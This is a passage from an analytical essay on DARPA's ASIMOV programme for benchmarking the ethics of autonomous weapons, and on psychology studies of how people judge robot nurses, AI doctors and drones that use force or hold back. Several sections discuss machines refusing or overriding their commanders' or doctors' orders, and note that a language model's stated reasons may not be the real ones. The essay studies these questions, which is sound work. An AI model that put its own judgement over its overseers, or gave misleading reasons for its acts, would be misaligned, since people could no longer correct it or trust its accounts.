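The programme also deliberately separates ethical reasoning from technical performance, such as recognising objects. This would help engineers identify which part of a weapon failed. But the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado might have done well on a test of ethical reasoning, so a readiness level would be weak evidence of safety without a separate test of perception.

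Testers also need access to the algorithm's internal steps. Arkin's governor would suit this requirement because it records which rule blocked an attack. A large network can generate reasons for a decision, but testers cannot be sure that those reasons produced it.

T. J. Klausutis, who managed the programme for DARPA, called the work "wildly aspirational" and said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." At a minimum, he expected it to help researchers agree on what to measure.

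The programme was planned as two 12-month phases, the second optional. If the contracts began around the time of the announcement, the programme would finish around the end of 2026. In January 2026, the programme's page, DARPA's *ASIMOV*, described its aims but gave no results. DARPA had said the work would be public and that it intended to release the tools openly, which would let outsiders check how the scores are calculated.

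### Commander's intent and ethical conduct

DARPA calls adherence to the commander's intent, the purpose behind an order, "a key facet" of the programme. Understanding that purpose can prevent harm. Suppose a commander orders an attack on a convoy to stop it from reinforcing the front, but the convoy turns round and goes home. A weapon that followed the literal order would still attack, while one designed to account for the purpose would hold its fire.

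But a commander can intend something unlawful. The people who sent a drone to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia apparently wanted it to attack there, so a drone that hit the propane tanks would have adhered to their intent.

Besides intent, DARPA's benchmark would consider the law of war, the rules of engagement, proportionate force and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, all of which the call lists. The result depends on how the contractors combine these measures, and the call asks them to propose the weights. If they average the scores, a high score for obedience could offset an unlawful attack. They could avoid this by counting a weapon's obedience only if it complies with the law.

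## Experiments on what people expect robots to do

If people expect different things of robots than of humans, it would be a mistake to start from the norms that already bind nurses and soldiers when writing a robot's rules or a benchmark's answer key. Since about 2015, psychologists have tested whether these expectations differ, using short written stories in which either a human or a machine makes a difficult decision. Each participant normally reads only one version, and the researchers compare the groups' ratings.

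People often dislike the idea of machines making decisions at all. Bigman and Gray report nine studies on this aversion in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, and find that it extends to medical and military decisions. They attribute it partly to a belief that machines lack a complete mind. But someone who objects to a machine making a decision can still think one choice would be better than the other, and a designer needs to know which choice they prefer.

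### A robot nurse and an unwilling patient

In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues used a story set in 2035. A doctor has ordered a nurse to make sure a patient takes a medicine, but the patient refuses it. The nurse, who is either a human or an advanced robot, has information suggesting that the medicine is not absolutely necessary. The nurse either medicates the patient by force or accepts the refusal. Participants rated the nurse's decision from 1 to 7 on ten items, such as whether it was morally right or inhumane.

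The first experiment had 135 participants, recruited at a public library in Espoo, Finland. They rated forced medication almost a full point lower when a robot did it. When the nurse accepted the refusal, the robot and the human scored about the same. Three more experiments tested possible explanations:

| Participants | What else varied | How much lower the robot scored for using force |
|---|---|---|
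| 135 at a library in Espoo | Nothing | 0.97 |
| 981 online | Nurse is competent / incompetent | 0.58 / 0.68 |
| 267 at a library in Helsinki | Patient lives / dies | 0.56 / 0.70 |
| 500 online | Doctor is a human or an AI | About 0.7 on average |

The paper reports a figure of 1.44 for the last experiment, but this matches the test statistic printed beside it only if it is the sum of the gaps for the two kinds of doctor. The gaps calculated from the published statistics are about 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations in all four experiments, which is fairly large for this kind of research.

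The nurse's competence strongly affected the ratings (partial η² = 0.20, about a fifth of the variation that other factors did not explain), but it didn't remove the gap. If a human nurse kept making mistakes, people slightly preferred that the nurse obey the doctor. This seems sensible, since a poor nurse's judgement is less reliable. They made no such exception for a robot that kept making mistakes, although the same reasoning applies to it.

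In the experiment on outcomes, some participants read that the patient died the next day of a sudden illness. They rated the nurse's decisions lower, even though the story did not connect the death with the decision. Replacing the human doctor with an AI made little difference to how people judged the use of force. People approved of disobedience most when a robot nurse defied an AI doctor.

Overall, participants preferred nurses who respected the patient's refusal. But refusing did this patient little harm, because the drug was not essential. People might judge differently if the patient would die without it. Laakasuo and colleagues cite work by Vanderelst and Willems in which people's ratings of a care robot depended on how ill the patient was and on whether the robot used force or repeated its request.

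The team also read the forced-medication story to 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97. Most reacted with aversion or fear. Many were so troubled by the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Some thought a human nurse would be worse, because a human would know what they were doing. Others said they could at least ask a human nurse for reasons.

That last objection has weakened since the interviews in 2017 and 2018. A robot with a language model can now discuss a doctor's order with a patient and pass on a question, though the reasons it gives may not be the real ones.

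### Ending life support

Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues ran eight experiments with 5,837 participants to find out when people judge a machine more harshly than a human (*Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, 2025). In the first two, a man has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident and will probably never wake up. A human or robot doctor either turns off his life support or keeps it on.

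People approved less of turning off life support when the doctor was a robot rather than a human, but judged robot and human doctors alike when they kept it on. This pattern appeared among 628 English speakers, where it was small (partial η² = 0.023), and among 301 Czech speakers. In further experiments, it persisted when the AI only recommended the decision and a human carried it out, but disappeared when a conscious patient asked to die. Doubts about the AI's competence and its ability to explain itself accounted for part of the effect.

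A simple rule would fit these results and those on forced medication: people accept a machine that does what the patient wants or leaves things as they are, and object to one that makes a drastic change nobody asked for. *Ethics 4.0*, which gave 524 people one of eight stories about a patient who refuses medicine, also fits this rule. Laakasuo and colleagues cite it as further evidence that people accept a robot's decision more readily if it respects the patient's will.

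But it is easy to find a rule that fits results after seeing them. Laakasuo and colleagues registered their predictions in advance, but none held consistently, so they ask readers to treat the experiments as exploratory. In the University of Turku's *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less*, Laakasuo says it is still "a scientific mystery" which decisions produce the effect.

### A missile strike near a child

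For the military case, *AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, adapts the plot of the film *Eye in the Sky*. Terrorists are preparing a suicide bombing, and military and legal commanders have approved a missile strike on them, but the blast would endanger a child. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI then either launches the missile or cancels the strike.

The first study recruited 720 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Few thought either decision was wrong, but the pattern differed for humans and machines:

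| Who decided | Said cancelling was wrong | Said launching was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human pilot | 26% | 15% |
| Drone or AI | 20% | 28% |

Ratings of blame followed a similar pattern. Participants blamed the pilot more than they blamed the machines for cancelling (d = 0.28, where d is the difference in standard deviations) and less for launching (d = 0.16). These effects are much smaller than those for the robot nurse.

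Two further studies, with 549 and 556 participants, tested whether people want pilots to launch and machines to hold back. Participants said what the pilot, drone or AI should do before learning what it did. About 83% said the pilot should launch, compared with 83% for the AI and 80% for the drone. People therefore applied the same norm to all three but blamed them differently for breaking it.

Malle and colleagues suggest that people see a pilot as part of a chain of command, so orders help to excuse a pilot who launches and count against one who cancels, while a machine seems more independent. To test this, they gave some pilots in the story full authority to decide. The ordinary pilot received over 20 points more blame (out of 100) for cancelling than for launching, but the pilot with full authority received only 8.5 points more. This supports the explanation, although the difference narrowly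 missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). When the researchers removed the word "autonomous" from all but the first mention of the drone, they no longer found a detectable difference between how people judged the drone and the pilot.

In the first study, 29% of those who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone denied that it could be a moral agent, commenting, for example, that it was merely programmed. The researchers excluded these people from the analysis, so the drone results cover only about half of those who read about it.

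### Sacrificing one miner to save four

The strike studies followed experiments that Malle, Scheutz and others published in 2015. In their scenario, a repairman or repair robot in a coal mine sees a runaway train carrying four miners. Switching the train to a side track would save them but kill a miner working there. People blamed the robot more than the repairman for failing to switch the train.

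People judged a robot more harshly than a human for holding back in the mine, but the reverse was true in the strike. This may be because the mine has no commander whose orders could make the repairman's choice more or less excusable. These studies do not give designers a general rule about whether machines should act or refrain. People also do not always want robots to save the greatest number. Laakasuo and colleagues describe a study of sea rescue by Sundvall and others in which people found it less acceptable for a robot than for a human lifeguard to sacrifice an innocent person to save those who had caused the accident.

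Later studies have mostly replicated the finding about the mine. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz) reports three more studies in which people blamed robots more for letting the four die than for sacrificing the one, but blamed humans more for sacrificing the one. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) reports an average effect of d = 0.25 in a series of studies with over 3,000 American participants. In its replications of the original study, people applied the same norms to robots and humans, as they did for the missile strike.

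Komatsu and colleagues then compared 712 people in Japan with 422 in the United States. In the version they used, the repairman or robot can stop the train by opening a chute, through which one miner would fall to his death.

| | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Said a human may open the chute | 39.7% | 56.8% |
| Said a robot may open the chute | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| Extra blame for a robot that does nothing | d = 0.42 | d = 0.24 |

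The Japanese participants allowed the robot more than the human, while the Americans made almost no distinction between them. Both groups blamed a robot more than a human for doing nothing. Komatsu and colleagues see this as evidence that blame works similarly in the two cultures. They may be right, but the American result was not statistically significant by itself. The Japanese participants were also students while the Americans were online workers, so culture was not the only difference between the groups.

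Across both countries combined, the effect was d = 0.36. If you picked at random one person who had judged the robot and one who had judged the human, the first would have assigned more blame about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Most of the variation in blame therefore comes from something other than whether people were judging a robot or a human.

### When a robot refuses an order

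Laakasuo and colleagues conclude from the nurse experiments that people prefer robots that can disobey orders in favour of moral principles. This conclusion is too broad because disobeying the doctor and respecting the patient are the same act in their stories, so the ratings cannot show whether people liked the disobedience or the respect for the patient. The researchers mention this problem themselves. A robot that refused to bring a drug the patient wanted would be just as disobedient but probably less popular.

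The missile study supports the narrower reading. Most participants wanted the strike to go ahead, and they blamed those who cancelled it more than those who launched it. People seem to judge a refusal mainly by whether they agree with the order. They blamed the machine less than a pilot for cancelling, though. This is mildly good news for a design such as Arkin's governor, which will sometimes hold fire when people want it to shoot.

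These stories all end soon after the machine acts. The participants had not given the order themselves and did not have to decide what to do next. A real doctor whose robot refused to medicate a patient could reconsider, send a nurse or have the robot reprogrammed. A commander might switch off the software that blocked the attack. Whether a refusal prevents harm depends on how the doctor or commander responds, which is hard to predict from participants' ratings of the robot's decision.

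### From stories to real robots

People can judge a situation differently when they are in it than when they read about it with time to think, all the relevant facts and nothing at stake. Laakasuo and colleagues argue that their stories are not too abstract, because the main result appeared in two cultures, both online and in the laboratory. But the laboratory participants also read a story on a screen, so this shows that the result is repeatable but not that it would occur on a ward. The researchers' finding that adding pictures to the mine story barely changed people's judgements is slightly better evidence.

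Some evidence suggests that people also blame robots in real encounters. Komatsu and colleagues cite a study in which about two thirds of people held a robot accountable for a mild wrong it committed during an interaction with them. In the American experiments on the mine, about two thirds of participants were willing to blame the robot. The similar proportions are encouraging, but one case involved a small social offence and the other a death.

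Readers also have to imagine the robot. When Komatsu and colleagues showed people six pictures and asked which was closest to the robot they had in mind, Japanese participants chose machine-like ones more often than Americans did. Tok, Powell and Guellaï (2026) reviewed 36 studies in *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* and found that human-like behaviour and cultural context can make people more likely to see a machine as a moral agent. Staff working with a real hospital robot can see what it looks like, and they soon learn what it can do.

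Experience may change what people will accept. A few of the care-home residents who needed the most help reacted less strongly to the story and supposed they would get used to anything. This could mean that familiarity removes a needless fear, or that people who have already lost some independence stop expecting better. In the second case, designers should not treat acceptance as approval.

The samples are another weakness. The care-home residents resemble the people a robot nurse would serve, but they gave interviews and did not take part in the experiments. Laakasuo and colleagues describe interviews with 30 physicians, who were unwilling to accept an AI's decisions without understanding the reasons and wanted to make the final decision. The first missile study used online workers, who probably know less about the law of war than a trained pilot. Nurses and soldiers might give different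 answers because they have seen the consequences of such decisions. They also have an interest in keeping those decisions for themselves.

### Approval and harm

A popular decision can still do harm. If 100 patients refused a drug and five of them would be seriously injured without it, a robot that accepted every refusal would be rated well in these experiments but leave five people injured. Forcing the drug on all 100 would also be harmful, and many people would consider it a worse wrong. We can't tell from the ratings which policy does less harm, because the nurse story does not say what the drug would have prevented.

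The missile story has a similar gap. Launching might kill one child and save many people from a bomb, so the popular choice may also kill fewer people. But the story assumes that the intelligence about the bombing is right. A real weapon could mistake a wedding for a meeting of terrorists, and public support for strikes on terrorists would not correct the error. Because legal commanders had approved the strike, the experiment also does not test what people would want if the law forbade it.

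The story in which the patient later died showed that people's ratings also depend on luck. A hospital might therefore get different rules from the public if it asked just after a death rather than a month earlier.

### Public judgement, professional codes and law

The case for using public judgement is that norms rest on a community's expectations, so asking its members is an obvious way to learn what those norms require. Malle argued on Robohub that robots entering daily life would be new members of a community. Malle and Scheutz accordingly define moral competence by what ordinary people expect of one another, without trying to say what "true" moral competence is. They also argue that people's judgements of lethal dilemmas can inform the moral and legal requirements for robots that can take or save lives.

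People can also stop using a robot that offends them, as the Danish porters did when they locked robots in rooms, and the robot then can't protect anyone. Much of what a hospital robot needs to know, such as who goes first at a lift, is not in any code.

But public approval cannot make a weapon lawful, and a strike that most voters support can still be a war crime. *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022) treats legitimacy as something researchers can measure in public opinion, separately from whether a strike complies with international law. A survey of voters or online workers is also unlikely to include the people most at risk from a strike, who live near the target.

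Law and professional codes have the advantage that people can read them in advance and hold someone to them. They also protect individuals against the majority. A competent patient's right to refuse treatment would give little protection if it depended on most people agreeing with the refusal. Opinion can also be closely divided. Of the 322 Japanese participants, 50.6% were in favour of letting the robot open the chute. A majority vote would therefore have allowed it, but in a group that size, chance could easily have reversed the result.

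However, codes also have gaps. Medical ethicists commonly list respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice as the main principles, but forced medication brings respect for autonomy into conflict with doing good and avoiding harm. The proportionality rule leaves a similar gap in the law of war. People must use judgement in these cases, and there is a good argument for consulting those who will live with the result.

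It therefore seems best to let law and professional codes set the limits and to use public judgement within them, giving most weight to the patients, staff or civilians the robot will affect. For instance, a hospital could ask its patients how often a robot may repeat a reminder, but it should not hold a vote on their right to refuse.

The experiments also give some reason to hold robots to a stricter norm than nurses. The law may allow staff to medicate a patient by force in some emergencies, but a hospital could forbid its robots to do so and have them call a person instead. This rule would be consistent with what people said in every version of the nurse experiment, and it would have little downside as long as someone can reach the patient in time.
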